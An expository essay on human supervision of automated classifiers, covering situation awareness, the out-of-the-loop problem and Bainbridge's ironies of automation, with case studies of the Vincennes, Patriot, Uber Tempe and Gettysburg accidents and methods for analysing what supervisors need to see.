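# Situation awareness and interface design in human supervision of automated classifying systems

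## Supervising an automated classifier: the job and the basic terms

An automated classifier assigns each case it receives to a category, called the case's label. A case may be an aircraft, a ship, a hospital patient or an event in a computer log. Some classifiers follow rules that engineers wrote, and others learned from examples. Where a wrong label can do harm, organisations often appoint a supervisor, a person who watches the labels and can question, correct or override them. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, began studying this kind of job decades ago in cockpits and process plants. Much of what they found is discouraging, because people who only watch automation tend to lose their understanding of the situation in which they may have to intervene. One question in interface design is how far a better display can prevent this.

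Shipping gives an idea of the scale. Ships broadcast their identity, position, speed and course by radio through the Automatic Identification System (AIS). *STCAD* (2026), a project that searches ship tracks for anomalies, used the Danish broadcasts for all of 2024, which contained about 6.89 billion messages from 38,026 vessels, or about 218 messages a second. Only 1,632 of those vessels were fishing vessels, and 8,170 had some other category or none. Nobody can read that many messages, so a machine has to sort them. *Machine Learning-Based Classification of Vessel Types in Straits Using AIS Tracks* (2025) points out that many vessels engaged in smuggling or illegal fishing misreport their type or tamper with their AIS data, which is a good reason to infer a vessel's type from its movements. A classifier that labelled 99% of the vessels in the Danish data correctly would still mislabel about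 380 of them, and those labels would look the same on the screen as the correct ones.

The supervisor has to find those few and decide what to do about them. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, divide the work into monitoring and intervening, which can mean correcting an output, halting a process, flagging a case or passing the decision up. On their account, whether a person catches errors depends on how detectable the errors are, how well the person can detect them, and how well the available interventions work. A display mostly affects how detectable errors are. It does little for a supervisor who sees an error but cannot act on it. Gaube and colleagues warn about arrangements that make people responsible for preventing harm they have no power to prevent.

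Engineers often describe such a person as "on the loop", though they don't all mean the same thing. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) follows Baum and Laux's distinction, in which a process produces no output without the person *in* the loop, while the person *on* the loop stands outside the normal chain of events and can prevent, modify or override the output. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) uses "on the loop" for a weaker position, in which events are too fast or too numerous for anyone to step in before an error occurs, and the person can at most switch the system off or change its settings afterwards. Displays of individual cases matter most for a person on the loop in Baum and Laux's sense, who still has time to look at them.

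### Label, behaviour, trend and intent

In a hypothetical example, a coastal watch officer supervises a classifier that labels the vessels in her area. One vessel, labelled "fishing", has slowed from 8 knots to 3 over 20 minutes while turning towards an undersea cable.

The label fits the present speed, since 3 knots is ordinary for a boat towing a net. Real systems also use speed this way. *Spatio-temporal characterisation of underwater noise through semantic trajectories* (2025) reconstructed the trips of fishing vessels in the northern Adriatic from positions 10 to 20 seconds apart and, where none of its other rules applied, assigned "fishing" or "navigation" according to average speed. The officer's classifier has made no mistake under a rule of that kind, but the track still gives the officer reason to ask why this vessel is slowing down here.

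The label, "fishing", is one of four kinds of statement involved here. The word can mislead because it may name either a type of vessel or a vessel's current activity. A fishing boat on its way home fits only the first meaning. The Adriatic system keeps permanent facts about a vessel separate from changeable ones such as its activity. In the watch officer's case, the label names an activity.

Behaviour is what the vessel is observably doing, here making 3 knots and heading towards the cable. The trend is the direction and rate of change, here a loss of 5 knots in 20 minutes (a quarter of a knot per minute), together with the turn. Summary figures easily lose trends. *Geometry-Informed Maritime Anomaly Detection Using Probabilistic Roadmaps* (2026) scores voyages on, among other things, the variance of their speed, which is roughly the average squared distance of each reading from the voyage's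 mean. A vessel that slows steadily from 8 knots to 3 has the same variance as one that speeds up steadily from 3 to 8, because variance does not depend on the order of the readings. The paper's measure of the sharpest acceleration is an absolute value, so it loses the sign as well. Both figures can pick out an erratic voyage, but the watch officer also needs to know whether the vessel is slowing down or speeding up.

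Intent is the purpose behind the behaviour, and no sensor measures it. The crew may be about to lower a net, have engine trouble, be waiting for another boat, or mean to drag an anchor across the cable, and any of these could produce the same 20 minutes of track. The roadmap system also counts the time a vessel spends inside a zone around a cable, on the reasoning that unusual lingering there may signal suspicious activity. Lingering is only a possible sign of intent, and the count stays at zero until the vessel enters the zone.

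### Three levels of situation awareness

The officer needs situation awareness to ask her question. The engineer Mica Endsley defined it in 1988, and the National Academies still use her definition, though researchers dispute how much the concept explains. Situation awareness has three levels, and a label contributes something different at each: perceiving what is present, comprehending what it means, and projecting what will happen soon.

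| Level | What the officer needs | What "fishing" supplies | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | The vessel's position, speed and heading; where the cable lies | That a vessel is there and the classifier has processed it | The measurements and their history |
| Comprehension | What slowing and turning mean in this place | One finished interpretation | The evidence for it, the rival interpretations, the cable |
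| Projection | Where the vessel will be soon, and what it will be doing | A loose expectation of more fishing | Whether it will stop, and when it could reach the cable |

A label therefore gives an officer a conclusion at the middle level, comprehension, which someone or something else has already reached. She gets the conclusion without the observations behind it, and if she doubts it, she has to collect them herself. The label also leaves out the boat's recent history, so the same word appears beside a boat that has trawled at 3 knots all morning and one that was doing 8 knots twenty minutes ago.

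The gap is widest at projection. If the vessel in the example keeps losing a quarter of a knot per minute, it will stop in 12 minutes, about 0.3 nautical miles further on. If it settles at 3 knots instead, it will cover one nautical mile in 20 minutes. The label "fishing" is compatible with both cases, but depending on how far away the cable is, the vessel might stop short of it in the first case and cross it in the second.

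The supervisor has to keep track of the classifier as well as the vessel. The National Academies hold that people who oversee an AI system need awareness of the system itself, including its status, the validity of its data, how confident it is and what it will do next. A label alone doesn't show whether the vessel's behavior has changed or only the classifier's output. Suppose the classifier switches from "navigation" to "fishing" when a vessel drops below 4 knots. In the example, the label would change at about the sixteenth minute, although the vessel was slowing just as it had been in the fifteenth. An officer who watched only the labels would see a sudden change instead of a gradual one, and then no change while the vessel kept slowing.

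### The out-of-the-loop problem

People who monitor automation become worse at noticing its failures and at taking over when it fails, which human-factors researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem. Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, describe operators who respond to malfunctions more slowly than people in active control do, and who may then not know how to correct them. Experiments have reproduced the slowdown. Researchers have proposed several causes, which can operate together.

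One problem is lapses of vigilance. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, drew on laboratory work going back to 1950 to claim that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. A highly reliable system, such as a classifier that is nearly always right, makes the problem worse. Kaber and Endsley note that over-trust, which they call complacency, usually develops with highly reliable automation because people have good reason to be confident in it.

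Another proposed cause is the change from active to passive processing. Somebody who classifies vessels herself has to look at speed, course and surroundings, but can skip most of that if she only has to agree or disagree with a ready-made answer. In its design guidance on automation, the US aviation regulator, the FAA, requires that users have an active role through meaningful tasks, because their awareness of the system's state "cannot be sustained passively". Busywork is not enough. Bainbridge notes that operators made to keep a written log, an old remedy, can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An officer can probably click "confirm" on each label in the same way.

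Another cause is poorer feedback. An automatic controller can hide a developing fault by compensating for it, so that, as Bainbridge puts it, trends do not become apparent "until they are beyond control". A classifier's label can have a similar effect on the person watching, because it may stay the same during a long and steady change in the measurements, although the classifier controls nothing and so cannot mask the fault itself. The last of the usual causes is loss of skill, the starting point of Bainbridge's larger argument.

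In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) object to using the word "loop" for decision systems. They say the term comes from machines with a control loop, in which information flows in from sensors and instructions flow back to motors, and that decision systems have no such return path. The objection is fair, because the watch officer never steered the vessel, so automation cannot have taken the steering away from her. But Wilson and colleagues also distinguish the control loop from an information loop, and they read the early work on the out-of-the-loop problem as mainly about information. The information loop is the one a classifier can push its supervisor out of, and the one a display can help her stay in.

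### Bainbridge's argument

Lisanne Bainbridge was a psychologist at University College London who wrote about process plants and flight decks. She observed that designers may regard the human operator as unreliable and inefficient and try to eliminate the operator from the system. They automate what they can and leave the operator the tasks they could not think how to automate. These tasks are an arbitrary collection, not selected because people do them well, and they include the hardest part of the work, dealing with abnormal conditions.

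The person is also out of practice. Physical skills deteriorate without use, and knowledge becomes harder to retrieve from memory the less often it is used. The person also lacks the current picture of the process that an operator in active control keeps in her head. This picture consists of predictions and decisions rather than raw readings, and it takes time to build. Bainbridge reports that manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to acquire it. Someone who has to take over suddenly from automation doesn't have that time. The watch officer's situation closely matches this one. The relevant history is 20 minutes long, and if she first looks at the vessel at the end of it, she has to reconstruct those minutes or do without them.

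The irony of monitoring is that designers install a machine because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that it is doing the job well. If rules fully specify the decisions, a computer applies them faster and to more variables than any person can follow in real time, so the person can judge only whether the results look acceptable. When the two disagree, it is unclear which should prevail, since the computer was brought in because human judgement fell short. Bainbridge concluded that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task". Later evidence gives this some support. Wilson and colleagues cite a review of more than a hundred studies in which combinations of people and AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The losses occurred where the AI was better than the people, while combining them improved performance where it was not.

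More recent papers extend the argument to newer systems. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies it to programmers who supervise coding agents and become less familiar with the code they have to review, although part of the evidence is self-reported. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites Green's survey of 41 government policies that require human oversight of algorithms. The survey concluded that people are largely unable to provide the oversight these policies require.

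Supervising a classifier is more feasible when the supervisor knows something the classifier does not. The task Bainbridge calls impossible is checking a machine's work with the same information and less speed. If a classifier uses speed but not the cable's position, the watch officer can consider that position instead of redoing the calculation. She keeps this advantage only while she can see the track and the cable and has enough practice to interpret them. Bainbridge's final irony is that the most successful automated systems, which seldom need intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

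### Four stages of automation

How much of the task the machine does is the degree of automation. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divide the task into four stages. In the coastal watch they look like this:

1. Information acquisition: receivers collect the broadcasts, and software joins the positions into tracks.
2. Information analysis: the classifier turns a track into a label.
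3. Decision recommendation: the system proposes a response, such as calling the vessel by radio.
4. Action: the system makes the call itself.

Designers can automate each stage fully, partly or not at all. The degree of automation rises as the machine does more within a stage and as it takes on later stages. Gaube and colleagues describe a hospital tool that highlights suspect regions on a head scan and gives a probability of bleeding. The tool automates information analysis, while a clinician still interprets the image and decides on treatment. If the hospital let the same tool sort patients without a clinician's review, the automation would extend to action, even if its analysis stayed the same.

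Strictly speaking, a classifier belongs to the analysis stage, but the way a display uses its labels can extend its role into decision-making. Suppose the coastal watch software dims every vessel labelled "fishing" so that the officer can concentrate on the rest. Although nobody designed the software to make recommendations, the label now determines which vessels she examines, and the vessel slowing down near the cable is among those she is least likely to look at.

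## Accidents in which the label and the behaviour disagreed

The coastal watch example is hypothetical, but real supervisors have acted on wrong labels, sometimes when data from their own sensors contradicted those labels. Four accidents are documented well enough to examine. In three of them, US forces fired on aircraft that posed no threat, and in the other, an automated test car hit a pedestrian. Software produced the labels in the Patriot missile battery and the car, but the crew of USS Vincennes assigned theirs by hand, so that accident is more relevant to displays than to classifiers.

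### USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, killing all 290 people aboard. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) contains his findings and endorsements by two officers senior to him, who disagreed with each other on some points.

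The ship's radar picked up the airliner as it took off. An operator entered it as "unknown, assumed enemy" when it crossed the coast. Then the identification supervisor saw a military transponder code on his indicator and announced an F-14. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, which is both a civil and a military airfield. Another crew member tagged the track "F-14" on the ship's large screens. The ship's Aegis combat system did not identify the aircraft as an F-14, and its record for the track held only the airliner's civil code. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pointed out that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to tell aircraft types apart.

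Fogarty concluded that the supervisor had attributed another aircraft's code to the airliner. The indicator accepted replies only from a certain distance, which the operator had to adjust by hand. The supervisor selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and then did not change the setting for almost 90 seconds. As the airliner flew on, the indicator continued to accept replies from the area around the airfield, where a parked military aircraft could have sent one. Atmospheric conditions that morning carried such signals unusually far.

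Flight 655 meanwhile behaved as airliners normally do after take-off, climbing steadily, staying inside its 20-mile-wide airway and broadcasting its civil code throughout. The ship's data tapes recorded the climb, although several crew members remembered a descent.

| Distance from the ship (nautical miles) | Altitude on the ship's tapes (feet) | What crew members recalled |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 9,200 | 10,300 feet |
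| 20 | 10,000 | A decrease that began between 25 and 20 miles |
| 15 | 11,000 | 11,000 feet (one operator); 7,700 feet (another) |
| 10 | 12,950 | 10,000 feet and falling (one operator); 7,800 feet (another) |

The captain, Will Rogers, and his senior staff worked from four large screens, each 42 inches square. The screens showed every track's position, course, speed and tag, but could not show altitude in real time. Altitude appeared on a smaller readout at each console, as one number in a list with the track number, course, speed, range and bearing. The list did not show the direction of change, so to tell whether an aircraft was climbing, an operator had to watch the number for a while or remember an earlier one.

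In the last minute or so, the tactical information coordinator reported over the internal voice circuit that the aircraft was descending. According to General George Crist, who endorsed the investigation report as head of US Central Command, the coordinator reported a descent of 1,000 feet per mile. The tapes show the airliner climbing about 300 feet for each mile it came closer. The coordinator repeated his warning whenever the circuit was free and was reportedly yelling by the end. The air-warfare officer beside Rogers passed the reports on without checking his own readout. Rogers was fighting Iranian gunboats and had his screen set to them, so he relied on what he heard. One officer had stood up and called out that the contact might be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers had raised a hand to acknowledge it. He decided to fire about 3 minutes and 40 seconds after he first learned of a possible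 threat from the air.

Crist censured the air-warfare officer, in a letter that the Secretary of Defense later ordered withdrawn, and wrote that a quick look at the readout would immediately have shown the altitude increasing. That is a little unfair to the officer, because a quick look shows only the current altitude, not whether it is rising or falling. It would still have helped him, because a reading of 12,000 feet would have contradicted the coordinator's belief that the aircraft had reached 11,000 feet before it began to descend.

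The frigate USS Sides, about 18 nautical miles away, was tracking the same airliner. Two of her crew recalled identifying it as a regular passenger flight. Her captain, David Carlson, judged it no threat. The U.S. Department of Defense report gives his reasons: the aircraft would not pass close to his ship, F-14s had little ability to attack ships, the aircraft gave off no fighter radar signals, and such flights had precedents. In *The Fog of War*, Cox (2018), director of the Navy's history office, writes that Carlson concluded it was an airliner, partly because it kept climbing, but did not say so because he assumed that the Aegis cruiser had a better picture than he did.

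Fogarty found no negligence. He judged that Rogers had acted prudently on the information he used and that Aegis had worked as designed. He also wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the combat system alone. He attributed the false reports that the aircraft was descending to stress and to what the Navy's medical advisers called "scenario fulfillment", in which people who already expect an attack unconsciously misinterpret incoming data to fit that expectation. His recommendations included an option to show altitude on the large screens and a transponder indicator that would follow the selected track automatically. Crowe suggested adding the words "ascending" or "descending". The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that the Secretary of Defense, Frank Carlucci, promised changes to the cruisers' displays when he presented the findings. The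 Navy later ran a research programme on such displays.

Retellings of the accident make the importance of the descent report seem clearer than it is. Crist thought it "may have been pivotal". Crowe thought it was unlikely to have been decisive, because only 20 to 30 seconds passed between the first such report and the decision to fire, and because an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles could still have attacked. Rogers called it one piece of information among many, and his list of reasons for firing has more than a dozen others, including the unanswered radio warnings and the military code.

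#### The track numbers

Another explanation for the reported descent is that Rogers received accurate data about the wrong aircraft. Combat systems give each track a number, and ships share these numbers over a data link. Vincennes first reported the airliner as track 4474. Soon afterwards its number changed to 4131, which Cox says was the number Sides had given it. The computer reassigned 4474 to a US Navy jet that was descending towards its carrier over the Gulf of Oman. Cox writes that Rogers then asked what 4474 was doing and was told that it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the Navy jet.

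The U.S. Department of Defense report supports parts of this account. Its timeline shows an operator calling up track 4474 for five seconds about two minutes before the launch. At that time, the number belonged to an aircraft 110 miles away flying at 448 knots. Several crew members remembered the supposed F-14 flying at about 445 or 450 knots, though the airliner never exceeded about 385. Fogarty ruled out a "track crossover problem" because no two aircraft had carried the same link number at the same time. That finding doesn't exclude the simpler possibility that someone used an old number.

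Dotterway (1992), in *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, a master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, statistically compared the recorded data with the witnesses' recollections. She concluded that the evidence supported Rogers's account, which involved confused track numbers and a second aircraft, and that stress had mattered less than the inquiry believed. Her sources included interviews with Rogers, who had an obvious interest in her conclusion. If she is right, an arrow showing climb or descent would not have been enough, because an operator who called up the wrong track would have seen an accurate arrow for a different aircraft.

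### The Patriot shootdowns, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, a US Army Patriot surface-to-air missile battery in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to base, killing both crew members. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the board of inquiry, the Patriot's software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars like the battery's own.

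The Tornado had just begun its descent to Ali Al Salem air base and was following the published speeds and heights for returning aircraft. Patriot's software identified hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of a reply to the system's electronic challenge. Its designers had made the criteria very broad to cover many types of anti-radiation missile from around the world, and the descending Tornado met them. The aircraft also sent no reply, most likely because its transponder had lost power without any warning in the cockpit.

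The crew's display showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They challenged the track, got no answer and had about a minute to decide. They fired in what they believed was self-defence. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their exercises had concentrated on generic threats rather than on spotting false alarms. Much of their communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so they relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could see little of the wider air picture. They had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted electronic challenge that all coalition aircraft were using.

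The British board listed eight contributory factors, including the classification criteria, the firing doctrine and training, the isolation of the battery and the faulty transponder. It judged a better understanding of the wider picture would probably have helped the crew recognise the Tornado as friendly. US Central Command officials gave a narrower account in *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (DVIDS, 2004), a report by the US military's news service. They said that the transponder failure resulted in the misidentification and that the investigators found no negligence.

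The Ministry of Defence summary says that if the crew had delayed firing, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The label fitted only one part of a longer manoeuvre. But if the target had been a real anti-radiation missile, a minute's delay would have given it time to reach the radar.

The accident also shows that a trend display cannot always expose a wrong label. The word "ascending" would have cast doubt on the label on the Vincennes, but in Kuwait an accurate "descending" would have made the label look more plausible. To cast doubt on the label in Kuwait, a display would have had to show something else, such as the air base ahead of the aircraft or the return route it was following.

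Patriots shot down a second coalition aircraft besides the Tornado. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed both incidents. The system had classified one aircraft as an anti-radiation missile and the other as a ballistic missile, and three aircrew died in all. The board described the operating protocol as largely automatic and said that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. That design would suit a heavy missile attack, but in the 30 days of the campaign Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties.

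Because so many friendly aircraft were flying, even a very low error rate could make a large share of the missile labels wrong. If the software had mistaken one friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have produced about four false missiles over 41,000 sorties, alongside the nine real ones. Nearly a third of its missile labels would then have been wrong, even though it had judged 99.99% of the friendly sorties correctly. The real proportion was lower but still bad. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory puts fratricides at 18% of Patriot engagements in the campaign, which is consistent with two friendly aircraft among eleven targets. The Defense Science Board called for more operator involvement and control, with changes to the software, displays and training.

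### The Uber test car in Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an automated test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its experimental driving system, and a safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

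The driving system's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, and the software classified her as a vehicle. Over the next few seconds it changed the label several times between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", but never labelled her a pedestrian. Streetsblog California's *Uber's Software Flaws Led to Fatal Crash* (2019) quotes the NTSB's explanation that she was crossing away from a crosswalk, and that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

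Her behaviour was much simpler than the labels. She was crossing from the left towards the car's lane. At an ordinary walking pace of about 1.4 metres per second, a person covers nearly 8 metres in 5.6 seconds, which is easily enough movement for a radar or laser scanner to measure. *Blind Spot*, a short news analysis of the findings, explains that the system lost this movement because the software reset its tracking each time it assigned a new label.

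A tracker calculates an object's speed and direction by comparing its current position with its recent ones. If the software starts a new track whenever the label changes, the new track has only one position, so the object does not appear to be moving. *Blind Spot* says that the system therefore failed to recognise that Herzberg was moving into the car's path. The forecast also depended on the label, because the software assigned no goal to an object it called "other". Developers can stabilise a label that keeps changing, but making the record of movement depend on the label was the worse fault. If the software had kept one track through all the changes, it could have detected that something was crossing the road without identifying it.

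For more than five seconds, the system tracked something in the road that it could not identify, without warning Vasquez. Smart Cities Dive, a news site, reports that the system recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. According to Streetsblog California, the alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, and Vasquez braked a full second after it. Heavy Duty Trucking, a trade magazine, notes that Uber had also switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted collision warning and automatic emergency braking while its own system was driving.

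It is hard to say what Vasquez believed about the road, because video from inside the car shows her looking down until the alarm. The NTSB's findings covered the driver, the software and the company. Heavy Duty Trucking reports that the board said an "inadequate safety culture" at the Uber division contributed to the crash. Short writes in the Streetsblog article that Uber had cut its test crews from two people per car to one person five months before the crash.

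### USS Gettysburg, 2024

On 22 December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18F Super Hornet over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another. The crew ejected, and nobody was seriously injured. Task & Purpose, a military news site, reports from the Navy's investigation that the Gettysburg mistook the jets, which were returning from strikes in Yemen, for anti-ship cruise missiles. As with the Tornado, a unit guarding against missiles mistook a returning friendly aircraft for one.

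The Navy released its investigation a year later. The official summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (U.S. Fleet Forces Command, 2025), lists three contributing causes: too little joint training between the cruiser and the rest of the carrier group, a lack of "forceful backup" aboard the cruiser, and a lack of cohesion across the group. "Forceful backup" is the Navy's term for crew members speaking up firmly when they think a colleague is making a mistake. The summary does not specify whether software or a person first applied the wrong label, or what the consoles showed.

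Press accounts of the full investigation add detail. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes a rapid series of missteps after a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. The defence publisher Janes notes that the group had been in the Red Sea for only about a week and had just carried out its first strike. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that investigators found the captain's decision to fire neither "reasonable" nor "prudent" given the information he had.

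Fogarty had reached the opposite conclusion about Rogers 37 years earlier, using much the same standard. The result of such a test depends heavily on the display, because the information a captain "has" could mean everything in the ship's computers or only what reached him. The Vincennes's computers held the correct altitude, but the inquiry judged Rogers by what his crew had told him.

### Explanations other than the display

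The official investigators did not treat a poor display as the main cause of any of the four accidents. There are several competing explanations, and some have better evidence.

Fogarty attributes the mistaken belief that the aircraft was descending to stress. This is plausible, given the gunfight, a jammed gun and a turn at 30 knots that threw books and loose equipment around the control room, but the evidence is indirect. The psychiatrist and physiologist who advised Fogarty arrived after the hearings had closed, and they inferred stress from the differences between the tapes and the testimony. The track-number theory could also explain some of those differences. So could another possibility Fogarty mentions, that the coordinator read out the range and his listeners took it for the altitude.

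The effect of the label is hard to separate from that of expectation. The Vincennes had been warned of a possible attack over the holiday weekend, and once somebody said "F-14", the crew could take later reports as confirmation. The captain of the Sides also heard the label and still judged the aircraft harmless, so the label was not impossible to resist. But the Sides was not in a gunfight and the airliner was not heading straight for her, so this is far from a controlled comparison. Crowe thought the crew would probably have acted the same way without the label, because the contact would have remained an "unidentified assumed hostile".

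Procedure and organisation played a part in all the accidents. Rogers had moved his best air-warfare officer to the seat beside him and left a less experienced one in the regular post. Fogarty thought that the coordinator saw this second officer as weak and took the lead himself. Crist concluded that the change had removed a check on the information from the operators. In Kuwait the battery lacked the links through which somebody else might have corrected it. The Navy's use of the phrase "forceful backup" about the Gettysburg suggests that a similar check was missing there. A colleague who can see that an aircraft is climbing can partly substitute for an altitude arrow by saying so, provided that somebody listens.

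Training overlaps with the problem of trust. The Army had taught the Patriot crews to believe the system and shoot early, and they did so. A clearer screen would have had to counteract that training. Distraction is the strongest rival explanation for the Tempe crash, because no visual display can help a driver who is not looking at it, though an earlier alarm might have. Such lapses of vigilance are a known hazard of monitoring work, and Uber had removed the second person who might have noticed.

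Most of these explanations are compatible with a display problem. A stressed operator has more trouble remembering the last altitude reading, and an isolated crew depends more on its own screen. But the explanations also suggest that a better display alone would have left many of each accident's causes in place.

### What accident reports cannot show

Accident investigators examine the day on which a display failed its users and have little reason to count the days on which it did not. The U.S. Department of Defense report states that in the month before the shootdown, US ships in the Gulf issued 150 radio challenges, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and two to commercial flights. This only hints at how often displays did not fail, because the ships carried different equipment and the count does not show what their operators saw or how many nearly fired. The Defense Science Board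 has better figures. The system that shot down two friendly aircraft also engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened its assigned areas, eight of them successfully and the ninth probably so. If the Army had made its crews slower to trust the label, it might have saved the Tornado but let a missile through.

The record of what people saw is also incomplete. Investigators could recover detailed radar data from the Vincennes but not the data from its display system, so they could not establish what Rogers and his air-warfare officer had selected on their consoles. They depended instead on memory, which proved unreliable. One operator said he could not get the figure of 7,800 feet out of his mind. The ship's air controller also remembered it, and Fogarty traced the controller's figure to 33 seconds after the missile struck, when the airliner was falling into the sea.

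A report also cannot establish that a different display would have prevented the loss. If the large screens on the Vincennes had shown "ascending" next to the tag "F-14", Rogers might not have looked, because he was watching the gunboats. If he had looked, he would still have faced an aircraft that had taken off from a military airfield, was approaching at five or six miles a minute and did not answer his warnings. The evidence supports little more than Fogarty's remark that Rogers "might not have engaged" had he relied on the system alone, and Crowe, with the same evidence, leaned towards the opposite view.

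Later safety records don't settle the question either, because organisations usually change several things at once after an accident. According to Short, Uber put a second person back in its cars, gave its drivers more training on distraction, improved its tracking and switched on automatic emergency stops. If its cars then hit nobody, no one could tell which change was responsible. To isolate the effect of a display, researchers have to show comparable groups of people the same cases on different screens, including some with wrong labels, and count how often each group notices the errors.

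## Finding out what the supervisor must know

Human-factors researchers recommend deciding what to show on a screen by first working out what the supervisor needs to know to do the job, though designers are often tempted to start from the data the sensors already supply. Researchers have developed several methods for working this out. Some begin with the supervisor's goals, some with the habits of experts, and others with the physical world the supervisor is watching.

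### Goals, decisions and information

Endsley, in *Determining SA Requirements*, describes a method called goal-directed task analysis. An analyst interviews people who know the job and works downwards:

1. What must the person achieve, and what smaller goals does that involve?
2. What decisions does each goal require?
3. What information does each decision require, at each of the three levels of situation awareness (perception, comprehension and projection)?

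Ordinary task analysis records what people do, while goal-directed task analysis examines their goals and decisions. *Goal directed task analysis situation awareness* (Haffaci, 2021) draws this contrast in a study of ship pilots. The difference matters a great deal once a classifier is in use. The coastal watch officer's actions might then shrink to reading labels and clicking "confirm", and a designer who worked from a list of those actions would give her a column of labels and a button, even though her goal is still to keep vessels from damaging the cable.

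Goals also determine what a label means to the person reading it. The label "fishing vessel" might reassure a coastal watch officer but would worry a submariner. Lamoureux and Colbert (2014), in *Requirements for VICTORIA Class Fire Control System*, interviewed Canadian naval personnel about how submarine crews keep track of nearby vessels. In peacetime the crews give fishing vessels the highest priority after torpedoes, ahead of other submarines, because fishing vessels drift and trail nets.

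For the officer with the slowing vessel, part of the analysis might look like this:

| Decision | Perception | Comprehension | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this vessel a danger to the cable? | Its position, speed and course over the past 20 minutes; the cable's route and depth | Whether slowing and turning are normal for fishing boats in this place | Whether it will reach the cable, and when |
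| Can I rely on the label? | The label, when it last changed, and any gaps in the data | Whether the vessel changed its behaviour or only crossed a threshold in the classifier | Whether the label will change again if the vessel keeps slowing |
| Should I act now or wait? | Earlier radio calls and replies; the position of the nearest patrol boat | How much time the crew would need to answer and turn away | Whether the patrol boat could get there first |

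The projection column needs the most work from the designer, because its entries usually have to be calculated. Suppose the vessel is one nautical mile from the cable and approaching it at 3 knots, while the nearest patrol boat is 10 nautical miles away and can make 25 knots. The vessel will reach the cable in 20 minutes, and the patrol boat will need 24. It is already too late for the officer to rely on the patrol boat alone, but if the screen showed only positions and speeds, she would have to calculate this herself.

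Several entries in the table are also missing from the vessel's AIS broadcasts, including the cable's route, the habits of local fishing boats and the patrol boat's location. An analyst who started from the AIS data would have had no reason to write them down.

The method is not fully standardised. In *Goal Directed Task Analysis* (2024), a discussion on the website of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, a practitioner reported finding no published details of how to turn interviews into a tree of goals, decisions and information. Endsley (2024) replied that she drafts as much of the tree as she can, then adds to it or restructures it after each later interview. Experts concentrate on different goals, so the gaps in the draft show her what to ask next. Ten years earlier, a conference panel (Bisantz, Endsley and colleagues, 2014) had noted that there was little guidance on how to do this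 kind of analysis well or judge the quality of someone else's. Two competent analysts could therefore produce different trees for the same job, and a design team would have no agreed way to choose between them.

### What experts actually use

People who are good at a job often cannot explain how they do it. The Canadian submariners used a plot of each contact's direction against time. They could explain one rule for reading it, that a vessel is closest when its direction is changing fastest. When Lamoureux and Colbert asked how they got the rest of the information from the plot, the submariners said it came with understanding and experience. The analysts concluded that identifying the subtler cues would probably require interviews based on specific scenarios.

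Cognitive task analysis covers methods that try to recover this kind of knowledge. Beth Crandall, Gary Klein and their colleagues developed one of them, the critical decision method. As the training organisation Global Cognition describes it, the interviewer asks experienced people to recount some of the hardest cases they have faced, then asks how they assessed the situation and chose what to do. The questions are about particular moments in real events, so the experts don't have to explain their expertise in general terms.

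The US Navy paid for an unusually thorough analysis of this kind after one of its ships shot down Iran Air Flight 655. Its research programme, Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), studied captains and their tactical action officers, who direct a ship's fighting from its combat information centre. In *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making*, Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly (1996) name the attack on USS Stark as a second motive. The Stark's commander had held his fire because he believed an approaching aircraft was harmless, so a display that only made crews more reluctant to shoot would not have helped him.

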